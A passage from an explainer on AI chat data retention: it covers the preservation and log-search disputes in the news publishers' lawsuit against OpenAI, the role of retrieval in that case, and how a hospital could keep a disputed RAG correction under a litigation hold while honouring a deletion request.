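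These are one side's allegations. In August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on the evidence process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). But Wang had said in February that whether OpenAI had complied was an ongoing issue. OpenAI's ordinary terms promised deletion, the order required preservation, and the two sides disagree about what happened, so someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 can't tell from OpenAI's public statements whether it still exists.

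They also disagree about whether OpenAI could search its logs. In May 2025, an OpenAI engineer told the court that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content and would have to build one. The News Plaintiffs say that his April 2026 testimony contradicted this. The answer also matters for deletion requests. Mrs Keller doesn't use ChatGPT, so OpenAI could find her in clinicians' conversations only by searching their content.

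### Retrieval in the lawsuit

In some of the 20 million conversations, ChatGPT used RAG, fetching web pages to answer a question. The News Plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's substitutions left these conversations underrepresented. The retrieved pages were news articles, so the conversations provide no evidence of leaks from private document stores. The preservation order covered output logs and did not mention vector databases or customers' document collections. The risk for a private RAG system is that prompts and answers will carry stored text into a supplier's logs.

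The legal argument about retrieval in this case concerns copyright. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation asked on October 29, 2026, to file a brief arguing that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably lawful but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

At the start of November 2026, the judge had not decided whether to resolve the copyright claims without a trial. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to October 30, lists no ruling on the sanctions request.

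### When an operator has to keep the evidence

A hospital can face the same conflict in its own store. If the 86-year-old man has a stroke and his family sues over the dose, correction C-208 may be evidence of what the assistant told his clinician. The hospital might then have to keep the correction even though Mrs Keller has asked for its deletion.

The hospital can keep C-208, the relevant prompt and the answer without leaving them in use. It can move them to a restricted archive, remove them from the index and the cache, and give access only to the people handling the claim. It should tell Mrs Keller what it has kept and why. It should also record which event will end the hold, because otherwise nobody may remember to delete the archive when the lawsuit is over.
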